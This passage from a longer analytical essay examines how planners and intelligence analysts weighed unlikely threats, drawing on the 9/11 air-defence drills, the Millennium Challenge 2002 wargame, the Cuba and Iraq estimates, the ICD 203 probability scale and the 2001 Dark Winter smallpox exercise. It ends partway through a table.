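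Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or even hundreds of thousands of threat reports. The Commission wanted to make imagination a routine part of government work instead of relying on unusually creative officials to speak up. It pointed to a method that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor, in which analysts think through how a surprise attack might be launched, identify the signs that would precede the most dangerous versions, collect intelligence on those signs, and arrange defences or at least earlier warning. The Commission found no evidence that agencies regularly did this for al-Qaeda outside the area of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Later reforms of intelligence analysis had a similar aim.

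Unlike Schelling's warning about the unfamiliar, the four steps would have given a planner some reason to prefer one odd scenario over another. But they help only if somebody acts on the result. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president's permission to shoot, and had no mechanism for getting it. The exercise ended without clearly resolving the problem.

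### What the drill could have changed

Running the NORAD scenario in April 2001 would probably not have saved the Pentagon. The main failure was that the air defenders learned of the hijackings too late, as the Air Force history *The First 109 Minutes* (Jones 2011) shows. The FAA told them about the first hijacked plane eight and a half minutes before it hit the World Trade Center. They heard about the second almost as it crashed, and about the fourth only after it had crashed in Pennsylvania. They also had only fourteen fighters guarding the continental United States, four of them in the Northeast.

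Flight 77, which hit the Pentagon, is the most useful case. FAA staff believed it was in distress by 9:00 at the latest, but they did not tell the air defenders until 9:34, and then said only that the plane was missing. It crashed less than four minutes later. Fighters that morning took about six minutes to get airborne after an order to launch, so a call at 9:00 could have put jets in the air half an hour before the crash. The pilots would still have needed to find the airliner after the hijackers had switched off its identifying transponder, and to get authorisation to shoot it down.

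The FAA's procedures relied on the pilot staying at the controls and signaling a hijacking by radio or with a special code. The hijackers killed or disabled the pilots, so no signal came. When a plane went silent, controllers usually assumed that its equipment had failed or that it had crashed, and they had never trained for a suicide hijacking. A drill would have exposed this weakness only if it had included a domestic flight, a silent cockpit and FAA controllers among the players. According to the Commission, the proposed event had an airliner approaching from overseas, which would have left time to identify it and launch fighters.

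The drill might still have raised the question of who could order a shootdown, or made some officers quicker to believe what was happening. Experience of a real hijacking did help a little. The officer who ran the Northeast air defence sector on September 11 and the lead pilot of the first pair of fighters had both worked on one in 1993, when a man forced a Lufthansa jet to fly to New York. But in that case the fighters needed more than six hours to get behind the plane. Clarke's exercise had also exposed the shootdown problem three years earlier, which is another reason to expect only modest benefits from the drill. Kara's *9-11* (2009), a blog post by a former member of the Commission's staff, concludes that the exercise history had not prepared NORAD for the attacks. In Kara's view, the real remedy was a direct line between air traffic controllers and air defenders, which came into use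 afterwards.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The following summer the US military ran a much bigger exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, in which the enemy did something the organisers had not allowed for. Congress had ordered the exercise, and Joint Forces Command, then responsible for developing new ways for the services to fight together, ran it from July 24 to August 15. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by an analyst at the command, gives the cost as $250 million. More than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations. A network of 42 computer models simulated most of the fighting, while live troops carried out some of the landings and ground operations.

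The command set the game in 2007 and wanted to assess its concept of "rapid decisive operations". A well-informed, closely networked force was supposed to end a war quickly by using weapons and diplomatic and economic pressure against whatever held the enemy together. The concept relied on "operational net assessment", a process for pooling what the government knew about an enemy so that commanders could predict the effects of their actions.

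*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account of the exercise, based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. A blue team of 350 played the United States under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. A red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played a hostile Gulf power widely understood to represent Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally chosen Van Riper and announced before the start that red had "the ability to win here".

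Blue opened with an ultimatum whose terms red could not accept. Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. His forces fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the ships' defences and, by Zenko's count, sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Bell admitted that red had "sunk my damn navy", which Van Riper said took five or ten minutes.

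The controllers did not let the losses stand. Most accounts say simply that they refloated the fleet, but the details are in Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024 after an eleven-year wait, according to the National Security Archive (2024). A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare had assessed the damage, and found that red had destroyed major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that red had destroyed only four ships, none of them of either kind. Van Riper's report gives the basis for their number as the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". (JTF stands for joint task force, the blue side.)

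### The organisers' reasons

Kernan answered his critics at a press briefing, transcribed as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He argued, among other things, that he had little time. Real paratroopers, marines and aircraft were waiting to practise a forced landing, and he had the C-17 transport planes for only 36 hours because of operations elsewhere. If the simulated fleet had stayed sunk, the live landing would have had no fleet to support it. In a real war, commanders would have waited and rebuilt, but Kernan told Zenko that he "didn't have a lot of choice."

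He also argued that the sinking was partly an accident of the simulation. Peacetime rules required the real ships to use certain training lanes close to shore, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match, so red found it just off the coast instead of over the horizon. The staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences, because in the model they kept firing at civilian traffic. The Navy complained that it never fought this way.

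These are good reasons to doubt that red would have sunk 19 ships in a real war, but they don't show that the attack would have failed. According to Van Riper's report, staff found that the simulation had prevented some blue missiles from shooting down missiles that red fired from aircraft. The damage assessor removed every hit by red's air-launched missiles and found that blue would have lost one ship fewer. This doesn't answer Kernan's point about the fleet's position. But Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment with Kernan, still drew a lesson from the attack, which was that blue's staff had not seen it coming even though operational net assessment was supposed to warn of such things.

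### The limits on red

The argument is harder to settle because the controllers didn't only refloat the ships. They also restricted what red could do, before and after the attack. Refloating the ships alone would be fairly easy to defend, since gamers often reset a game so that people can keep learning from it.

Some restrictions applied from the start. Red had to supply detailed evidence for every capability it wanted, while blue could use weapons that would not exist by 2007. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Red also could not attack blue's forces as they sailed into the Gulf in the seventeen days before play began.

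From July 29 the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that blue could find and destroy the launchers, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. They also barred red from firing on the transport aircraft carrying blue's troops. Van Riper stopped commanding red six days into play and stayed on as an adviser. On August 5, when blue could not gather enough force to capture four disputed islands, the controllers told red to write a surrender for the troops on two of them. Blue's intelligence could not find the red commander, so the staff scripted his location each day until his planned death on August 9.

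Red's request to use sarin, a nerve agent, is the clearest example of how the controllers ruled on realism. Van Riper asked on July 29, and the director refused because a chemical attack did not fit the personality written for red's commander. Van Riper replied in his report that the official profile plainly included using chemical weapons if blue invaded the mainland. When red asked again on August 1, the controllers said that blue's response would involve material too highly classified for the exercise. In September Kernan added that persistent chemicals on the landing zone would have forced real troops to wait for days, and he didn't have the time. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) suggests another reason, that it would have meant attacking live troops.

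Only the first of these reasons concerns what an enemy would do. The others are respectable, but they concern the exercise and would have applied just as strongly if everyone had agreed that a real enemy was certain to use sarin.

### What the official report found

Kernan and his colleagues denied fixing the result, but Joint Forces Command conceded much of Van Riper's case in a final report that became public years later. Zenko quotes the command as admitting that red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", which guaranteed blue an operational victory. The command also accepted that rule changes early in play had caused confusion and might have given blue an advantage. It attributed red's initial success largely to blue's reliance on well-known American tactics.

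Scripting undermined some findings more than others. Bell stayed in touch with more than 400 planners while flying across the country, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. This is evidence that the communications worked, and it doesn't depend on whether red was free to fight back. Myers lists shared communications tools and a standing headquarters for joint operations as ready for immediate investment, and operational net assessment as needing more work, which was more cautious than the publicity. But the experiment's central hypothesis was that a force using all these ideas could conduct rapid decisive operations against "a determined 2007 enemy". A game whose controllers chose the ending could not test that, yet Myers concluded that American forces would be able to fight this way within the decade if they adopted the recommendations.

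Zenko notes that Van Riper already distrusted the concepts being tested and set out to beat them, and Van Riper's report covers only what the red team could see. His view that Millennium Challenge should count only as a training exercise seems to undervalue its communications tests. But the organisers' own report supports what he said about scripting.

The evidence of the exercise's influence comes mostly from participants. Kernan said that General Tommy Franks, then running the war in Afghanistan, was already fitting the airborne planning system into his own aircraft. Bell became a keen advocate of red teams and told Zenko that he had ordered at least 20 to be created in later commands. Zenko does not name any ship, purchase or war plan that changed because the red team sank the fleet.

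### When realism depends on the purpose

In both exercises, the ruling that an event was unrealistic depended partly on the purpose of the exercise, as well as on what could happen in the world. The airliner did not suit a simulated war in Korea, and the sunken fleet did not suit a landing with borrowed aircraft. Planners with different aims could have accepted the same events. A team testing the Pentagon's air defences would have wanted the airliner, and a team testing whether a carrier group could survive in the Gulf would have stopped when the carrier sank and studied why.

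No exercise can test everything, so staff can legitimately leave out events that do not serve its purpose. But if they leave out an event because it is inconvenient and record it as implausible, later readers may believe that experts had considered the danger and dismissed it. Readers may also, as with Millennium Challenge, hear that blue won and not know that the umpires had taken away red's best moves.

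Organisers could avoid some of this by recording which kind of reason they used and by keeping the original result on file when they reset a game. Kernan pointed out that a computer simulation, unlike live troops, can be stopped, reset and rerun as often as necessary. The command could have played the naval war to its end in simulation and run the live landing as a separate event. This would have taken more staff time, and Congress had required both live forces and simulation, but the carrier's survival would not have depended on the aircraft timetable.

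### The scenarios people remember

People remember rejected scenarios only when they later come true. When NORAD confirmed the airliner story in 2004, it said that planners had rejected "many others" as well, but nobody leaked an email about those. CBS's sources did not know which scenario the planners finally used.

This makes exercise planners look worse than they are. If they reject 200 proposals over some years, each with a 1% chance of coming true in the next decade, two will happen on average. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 87%, even though the planners were right that each was unlikely. Reporters will then find the memo in which the planners rejected it. To judge the planners fairly, a critic would need the whole list of proposals to compare how often the rejected and accepted ones came true. If the rates were the same, the planners' sense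 of realism did not help them pick the likelier scenarios.

Hindsight also makes the attack seem more probable than it did beforehand. The day after the watchdog group released the email, its leader, Danielle Brian, wrote to the Commission. *POGO letter to Hon. Thomas K. Kean* called the attack "what we now know was a very likely" one. The fact that the attack happened proves it was possible, but doesn't show that an officer in April 2001 should have thought it likely on the evidence then available. There was some evidence, including reports of a plot to crash an explosives-laden aircraft into an American city and a captured bomber's talk of flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. But it was scattered among the other warnings Clarke described, and no one has shown that the officers planning Positive Force had seen it.

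The same bias affects the reputation of Millennium Challenge. The Naval Institute's article compares it with the Japanese navy's wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which umpires reversed the sinking of several carriers that Japan then lost in the battle. People retell the Midway game because the battle went the same way. The National Security Archive publicises Van Riper's report as a forecast of the trouble the United States would meet in Iraq from 2003. The forecast was right about low-tech resistance in general, which did serious harm to American forces. But Van Riper's two most dramatic moves were a massed attack that sank a carrier group and a plan to use sarin against an invasion, and Iraq did neither in 2003.

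## Intelligence estimates on Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 2002

Unlike most exercise planners, intelligence analysts usually record why they dropped a scenario, because policymakers want their reasoning, and critics can return to it after the event. The most formal American product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a judgement that the intelligence agencies draft and agree on together. Two of the best-known estimates were badly wrong. In September 1962 the agencies thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but a spy plane photographed them there a month later. In October 2002 they were highly confident that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Both times the analysts relied on how the government they were assessing had behaved before.

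### The case against missiles in Cuba

From July 1962, Soviet ships carried large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. By 11 September, American intelligence had confirmed twelve sites for anti-aircraft missiles and at least 1,700 Soviet military personnel. On 19 September, the agencies approved a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a type of estimate produced more quickly than the usual one.

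The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was sending weapons to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The estimate assumed the Soviets knew that an offensive base might defeat this purpose by provoking an American invasion. It conceded that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but judged that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". It considered a submarine base more likely, and thought the Soviets might be tempted to send light bombers or short-range missiles.

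The argument from past practice mattered most because there was little direct evidence. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates, described the reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). The estimators looked at how cautiously Moscow had behaved in earlier Cold War crises and at how angry Americans were about Castro. They assumed that the Soviets understood this anger and asked whether they would take such a risk "in Cuba of all places", but Kent wrote that the pattern of Soviet policy "shouted out its negative".

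The estimators were in effect applying the consistency test, with past Soviet behaviour as the known fact. Schelling's complaint that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable doesn't quite fit, because they had explicitly considered the missiles. They went wrong by treating the lack of precedent as strong evidence that Moscow would not deploy them.

The reasoning also had a gap that someone could have noticed in September. If Moscow wanted to deter an American invasion, nuclear missiles would deter it better than anti-aircraft guns. Kent admitted that the estimators had not argued that the Soviets might see it this way. They had identified the motive but treated it as a reason to expect only defensive weapons.

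### John McCone's contrary view

CIA director John McCone disagreed with the estimate. He had been warning since August that the shipments might include medium-range missiles, and he kept making the argument by cable from France, where he was on his honeymoon while the estimate was being written. His reasoning, recorded in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, began with the anti-aircraft sites, which were expensive and seemed to exceed what Moscow had given most of its European allies. He suspected that the Soviets meant to keep American planes away while they installed something else.

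Headquarters cabled McCone the Board of National Estimates' reply in *Telegram 75341 from McCone, September 11* (1962). The board thought the sites had more reasonable explanations and pointed out that Cuba was "leaking like sieve" through people on the ground. It said a sudden crackdown on refugees and legal travel would be a strong sign of a secret buildup. McCone had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same leaks. He thought nobody would spend so much on security while letting refugees leave unless the aim was to stop overflights in particular.

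The two sides disagreed about how much the anti-aircraft sites should change an analyst's mind. Suppose an analyst initially put the chance of missiles at 10% and thought such sites were twice as likely if missiles were coming as if they weren't. Seeing the sites would raise the chance to about 18%. If the sites were equally likely either way, as the board more or less believed, the chance would stay at 10%. Neither side wrote down figures, so they couldn't see whether they disagreed about the initial chance of missiles or about how much the sites should change it.

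McCone also disputed the argument from precedent. On 20 September, after reading the estimate's conclusions, he cabled that a Soviet base in Cuba would give Moscow a valuable bargaining position in disputes elsewhere, so it might take an unexpected risk to get the base. The estimate lacked this kind of alternative account of Soviet aims.

McCone's record was not perfect. On 10 August he also speculated that the cargo might be electronic equipment for use against the launch site at Cape Canaveral, and on 7 September he suspected portable short-range missiles. But he repeatedly asked for more reconnaissance flights, which was a good response to uncertainty whichever theory was right.

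### The discovery in October

On 10 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, worried about losing a U-2 spy plane, so officials split one long flight over Cuba into four shorter ones. Bad weather then delayed them. On 4 October McCone complained that no flight had covered western Cuba for over a month. A U-2 crossed it on 14 October, met no resistance and photographed the missile sites. The agencies later identified sites for 36 launchers and judged that their evidence was consistent with the Soviet claim to have delivered 42 missiles.

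McCone had feared that the anti-aircraft missiles would stop overflights, and the flight showed that they did not. But the missiles had already helped hide the sites for a few weeks, because some officials believed flights over areas with such missiles were not allowed.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the episode in February 1963. Its report, printed in CIA's *The Aftermath*, blamed the estimate on poor intelligence coverage, the agencies' rigid belief that Moscow would not take the risk, and a lack of imagination in reading the signs they had. The advisers listed 35 such signs but admitted picking them with hindsight from a great volume of reports, some of which were false.

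They also found that the estimators had cautioned in the discussion that the agencies should carefully examine the possibility of missiles, even though deploying them would run counter to Soviet policy at the time. This caution was left out of the conclusions, which are the part that busy officials read.

### Kent's defence

Kent accepted that the estimate "came down on the wrong side" but thought the method was sound. The CIA's inspector general had found that only eight of more than a thousand reports from observers could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have made analysts reconsider, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also shown that many observers' reports were wrong.

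Kent also rejected estimates that only listed what Moscow might do, which he considered useless to planners. Estimates that assumed the worst each time, he argued, would either teach planners to ignore warnings or frighten them into a bad decision. He was scornful of red teams too. One intelligence service had employed former communists to imitate the Kremlin, and they gave impeccable Marxist answers that Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have paid attention to.

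Sherman Kent said that the intelligence agencies produced 50 to 80 estimates a year. With that many estimates, a few events that analysts rightly call unlikely will happen anyway, as will a few of the proposals that exercise planners reject. One failure therefore can't show that an estimate was unreasonable.

But the defence mostly concerns whether "unlikely" was the right word, and a president also needs to know what to do about an unlikely danger. Even a 10% chance of nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida would have justified a lot of reconnaissance. Kent wrote that a revision in early October should at most have softened "highly unlikely" and flagged a new uncertainty, and he doubted that this would have moved anyone to drastic action. Even a modest change, though, might have helped an official arguing for another reconnaissance flight.

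Kent's claim about Khrushchev is harder to accept. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote, and he thought the crisis had partly vindicated the estimate because the Americans reacted as strongly as the estimators had expected. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007), a reassessment in the CIA's journal, attributes the error to an unexamined assumption that Khrushchev was like a Western politician who understood American opinion. Khrushchev calculated that Washington would not dare to act once the missiles were operational, a possibility the estimators apparently never considered. Deploying the missiles also looks less foolish if the aim was to protect Castro, since Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba as part of the settlement.

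Opinion inside the CIA has been critical of Kent. The introduction to his collected essays, CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, calls the 1962 Cuba estimate one of the greatest blunders of its kind in the agencies' history. Smith notes that a few intelligence officers agreed with Kent that it was not a failure.

### The Iraq estimate

In 2002 the precedents pointed towards danger, because Saddam Hussein had the motive, experience and money to build weapons of mass destruction. He had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered how much he had hidden. They left Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq's illegal oil income then rose from $580 million a year to about $3 billion.

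The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002) presented this story largely as established. Analysts judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They also wrote that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. They admitted that they knew little about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, then immediately estimated it at a minimum of 100 tons and possibly 500. According to Gordon and Trainor, a December 2000 assessment had used similar evidence and the same 100-ton figure, but with caveats that the 2002 assessment left out.

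The analysts also used the story to explain away missing evidence. They believed, again with high confidence, that they were seeing only part of Iraq's work because Iraq was good at hiding it. Concealment makes a failed search less informative, but not worthless. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the weapons exist and thinks Iraq could hide them from four searches in five. One empty search should reduce the 90% to about 88%, and ten should reduce it to about 49%, assuming that the searches don't share a blind spot. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the invasion in March 2003, but the agencies did not revise the estimate.

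The nuclear case relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, which runs America's own nuclear programme, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq had made so little effort to hide the purchases. The Energy Department still accepted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but the State Department's analysts found the evidence for this inadequate.

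The 2002 estimate included a serious alternative to its main judgement on nuclear weapons, but none on chemical and biological weapons. No agency set out the possibility that Iraq had destroyed its stocks and was obstructing inspectors for some other reason, such as wanting Iran to fear it. In 1962, by contrast, the estimators had considered the possibility of missiles in Cuba and rejected it.

### What the 2005 commission found

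In February 2004, President Bush set up a commission under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb to examine whether the intelligence agencies could detect weapons of mass destruction and warn of them (WMD Commission 2005). The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reported that the commission told Bush the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons.

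The commissioners blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much rested on assumptions. The main error in the nuclear judgement was misreading the tubes. In the biological weapons judgement, it was relying heavily on an informant code-named Curveball, whose account of mobile laboratories proved unreliable. On chemical weapons, analysts had read too much into satellite pictures of tanker trucks at suspect sites. They saw more activity there in 2002 partly because satellites were photographing the sites more often.

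The commissioners found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. An earlier outside review, which the CIA published, found that the analysts had relied mostly on information from before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions. Ambiguous new information could then look like confirmation of those assumptions.

### How officials used the estimate

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* explains that members of the committee, not the White House, requested the estimate in September 2002, when the debate about war had already begun. The intelligence agencies had never written a full estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Vice President Dick Cheney had said publicly in August that there was no doubt Saddam had such weapons, so the estimate cannot have started the push for war.

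The 2002 estimate on Iraq supplied the official case for war. Congress voted to authorise force on 10 and 11 October, less than two weeks after the agencies finished it. CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), a shorter version for the public, opens by stating that Iraq "has continued" its programmes, whereas the classified text begins with the words "We judge". An appendix to an Australian parliamentary report, *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, marks every such phrase that the public version left out. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, then presented the intelligence to the United Nations in February 2003.

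Some doubts in the 2002 estimate on Iraq were easy to miss. In an annex on page 84, the State Department's analysts called claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". President Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government.

It is unclear how much the estimate influenced Bush's decision. Silberman said the commission had no authority to consider how policymakers used the intelligence, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that nobody could judge the commission's recommendations without that information, since White House pressure might have been part of the problem. This is a fair criticism of the commission's advice to push analysts harder.

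### Rules for alternatives and uncertainty

In December 2004, without waiting for the commission, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, largely in response to the earlier 9/11 Commission report. The law created a director of national intelligence and required the director to put someone in charge of ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis "as appropriate". The law equates alternative analysis with red-team analysis. The method, which Kent had mocked, involves deliberately developing explanations or futures other than the favoured one.

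The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director issued in 2007 and rewrote in January 2015. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, say how good their sources are, and explain why a judgement has changed. They should also consider alternatives, especially when an unlikely event could do great harm, and name signs that would make an alternative more likely. These rules are meant to protect statements like the caution that was dropped from the Cuba conclusions.

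The 2015 version also gave probability words fixed meanings:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

If Kent's "highly unlikely" meant roughly what "very unlikely" means on this scale, the Cuba estimate allowed up to a one-in-five chance of missiles. A president who saw that figure might have ordered flights at once. The scale is less useful for tail risks because its lowest term stops at 1%. It has no term for a disaster with a 0.4% chance, which was enough to justify the precaution in the earlier break-even example.

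Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, while confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a judgement that a coup is likely if the only source is a rumour. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The Iraq estimate would have broken this rule, which came later. King's *Key Judgments* (2003), the text a congressman entered in the Congressional Record, lists under moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon but was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009. A reader can't tell whether the moderate confidence applies to the absence of a bomb, the forecast or the dates.

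### "What if?" and high-impact, low-probability analysis

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) teaches methods for taking unlikely events seriously. In one of these, high-impact, low-probability analysis, the analyst first defines the event and explains why it would matter. The analyst then works out one or more plausible paths to it, adding triggers such as a leader's death or an economic shock, and lists the signs that would show each path had begun. Finally, the analyst identifies what could prevent a bad outcome or encourage a better one.

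In a "What if?" analysis, the analyst assumes that an event has happened and reasons backwards to how it could have come about. The analyst chooses a trigger, sets out what must have occurred at each stage, and looks for other routes to the same result. The analyst then weighs the consequences of each route and lists signs to check from time to time. Because the question is how the event could happen rather than whether it will, a sceptic can take part without conceding that it is likely.

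An analyst who assumed in September 1962 that Soviet missiles were already in Cuba would have had to explain how they got there. The missiles were about 68 feet long when packaged for shipping, and a CIA memorandum from November 1962 found that only seven of the Soviet cargo ships involved had hatches large enough for them. If analysts had worked this out before the crisis instead of after it, they could have watched those seven ships. This is easy to say in hindsight, but they could have answered the question with knowledge of Soviet missiles and ships alone, without an informant in the Kremlin.

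Both methods can leave readers more worried than the evidence justifies. Tversky and Kahneman found that a detailed path to an event makes it feel more probable, and a reader may remember the story but forget why analysts wrote it. Both methods also depend on which event someone picks. In 2002, a "What if?" paper on an Iraqi attack with smallpox would have strengthened the prevailing view, while one that assumed Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction would have tested it.

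### Whether the techniques help

Smith reports that since at least the mid-1990s senior policymakers have increasingly wanted estimates to include plausible scenarios, even unlikely ones if their impact would be high. There is little evidence that the formal techniques improve accuracy. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2016) found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate them. In a small sample of intelligence products, those that used the techniques tended to consider a wider range of outcomes. This is some evidence that the techniques broaden thinking, though analysts may also choose them when a question is already open.

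The best experiments concern a different method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list rival explanations and score each piece of evidence against all of them. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The analysts trained in it skipped some steps. The method may have made their judgements less consistent, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who did not use it were slightly more accurate. Making each analyst's probabilities add up properly and then averaging across analysts worked much better, cutting the average error by 61%.

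These experiments used a probability puzzle with a known answer and did not test "What if?" analysis. That method is mainly meant to find possibilities and warning signs, and it could do this well even if it were poor at setting probabilities. Researchers would have to test it differently, for example by checking whether groups that used it listed more of the events that later happened without also listing many more that did not.

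A simpler problem is that readers often don't follow the probability scale. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the directive's terms. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time with no guidance and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the word. A table that readers had to click on did not help much. Analysts could fix a good part of the problem by writing "very unlikely (5–20%)".

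### Disputes over the standards in 2025

In 2025 American officials argued over these standards in public. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, the press obtained a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. Officials dismissed the assessment as "low confidence". That label means the evidence is weak, so the actual setback could turn out to be longer or shorter than estimated.

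In July the CIA published a review of the January 2017 assessment that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidency. The reviewers criticised the rushed drafting and the CIA and FBI's high confidence that Vladimir Putin wanted Trump to win.

In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a public set of long-range scenarios published every four years since 1997. Her office said that a draft of the next edition had violated analytic standards and promoted a political agenda. Directive 203 also requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, and critics thought Gabbard herself was ignoring that requirement. In May she had dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, weeks after its analysts contradicted Trump's claim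 that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang in the United States. Her office said the dismissals were meant to end the politicisation of intelligence.

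## The Dark Winter smallpox exercise of 2001

In the late 1990s a group of American doctors and security specialists wanted the government to prepare for a biological attack, but many officials doubted one would happen. Smallpox worried the group most. Nobody had caught the disease since 1978, and the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so most Americans had little protection. Donald Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, said openly that an attack was unlikely but would be "a real catastrophe". According to Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a history of planning for health emergencies, government experts at a 1999 meeting all ranked smallpox as the main biological threat because of the harm it could do, not the likelihood of an attack.

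Tara O'Toole, Henderson's colleague at a Johns Hopkins University centre on biodefence, first tried writing a scenario. *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999) describes an attack on an American city, while conceding that only terrorists backed by a rogue state could get the virus. Lakoff judges that such stories did not make officials feel the urgency that their writers felt. The advocates then designed an exercise and recruited well-known people to play in it.

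Dark Winter took place at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account, credits the idea to John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins designed the exercise with two people from ANSER, a research company. An Oklahoma institute for preventing terrorism paid for it. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. Former directors of the CIA and FBI played their old jobs, and Frank Keating, the serving governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Nobody played the attackers, so it was a tabletop exercise, although the organisers called it a war game.

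### The three meetings

The players met three times as the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions. The script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), set the meetings on 9, 15 and 22 December 2002. At the first, the players expected to discuss Iraqi troops near Kuwait, but learned that Oklahoma City had 20 confirmed cases of smallpox. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for about 280 million people. Barrett (2006) reports in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* that the players chose to vaccinate only patients' contacts and the people dealing with the outbreak, which would use about a million doses.

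By the second meeting, 2,000 people were ill in 15 states and only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remained. According to the briefing slides, 1.75 million doses had gone to the armed forces and National Guard, and 9 million had gone to the states in four days as cases rose and political pressure grew. The players had chosen a policy that would conserve vaccine, but the script had officials abandon it between meetings.

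Texas then closed its border with Oklahoma, and the players argued over whether the president should take command of the states' National Guard troops. By the last meeting there were 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people had died, and the vaccine had run out. The exercise ended with a slide that projected 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February and labeled the numbers "highly speculative". Lakoff writes that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster.

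The designers had decided in advance to direct attention to the vaccine shortage, poor information about the spread of the disease and unclear lines between federal and state authority. It is therefore unsurprising that the players noticed these problems, which limits what the exercise can show. The players' reactions are better evidence. Hamre told Congress that they had expected to talk about the mechanisms of government and ended up asking "how do we save democracy in America?" Most had spent their careers on security, and the exercise showed that they found an epidemic unfamiliar.

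### The tenfold assumption

The size of the disaster depended mostly on how many people each patient infected. The designers assumed that the attack infected 3,000 people, that each patient infected ten others, and that a new generation of cases appeared every 17 days. The table compares their projection with the same calculation using fewer infections per patient.

| New infections per case | 17 December | 3 January | 20 January | 6 February |
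|---|---|---|---|---|
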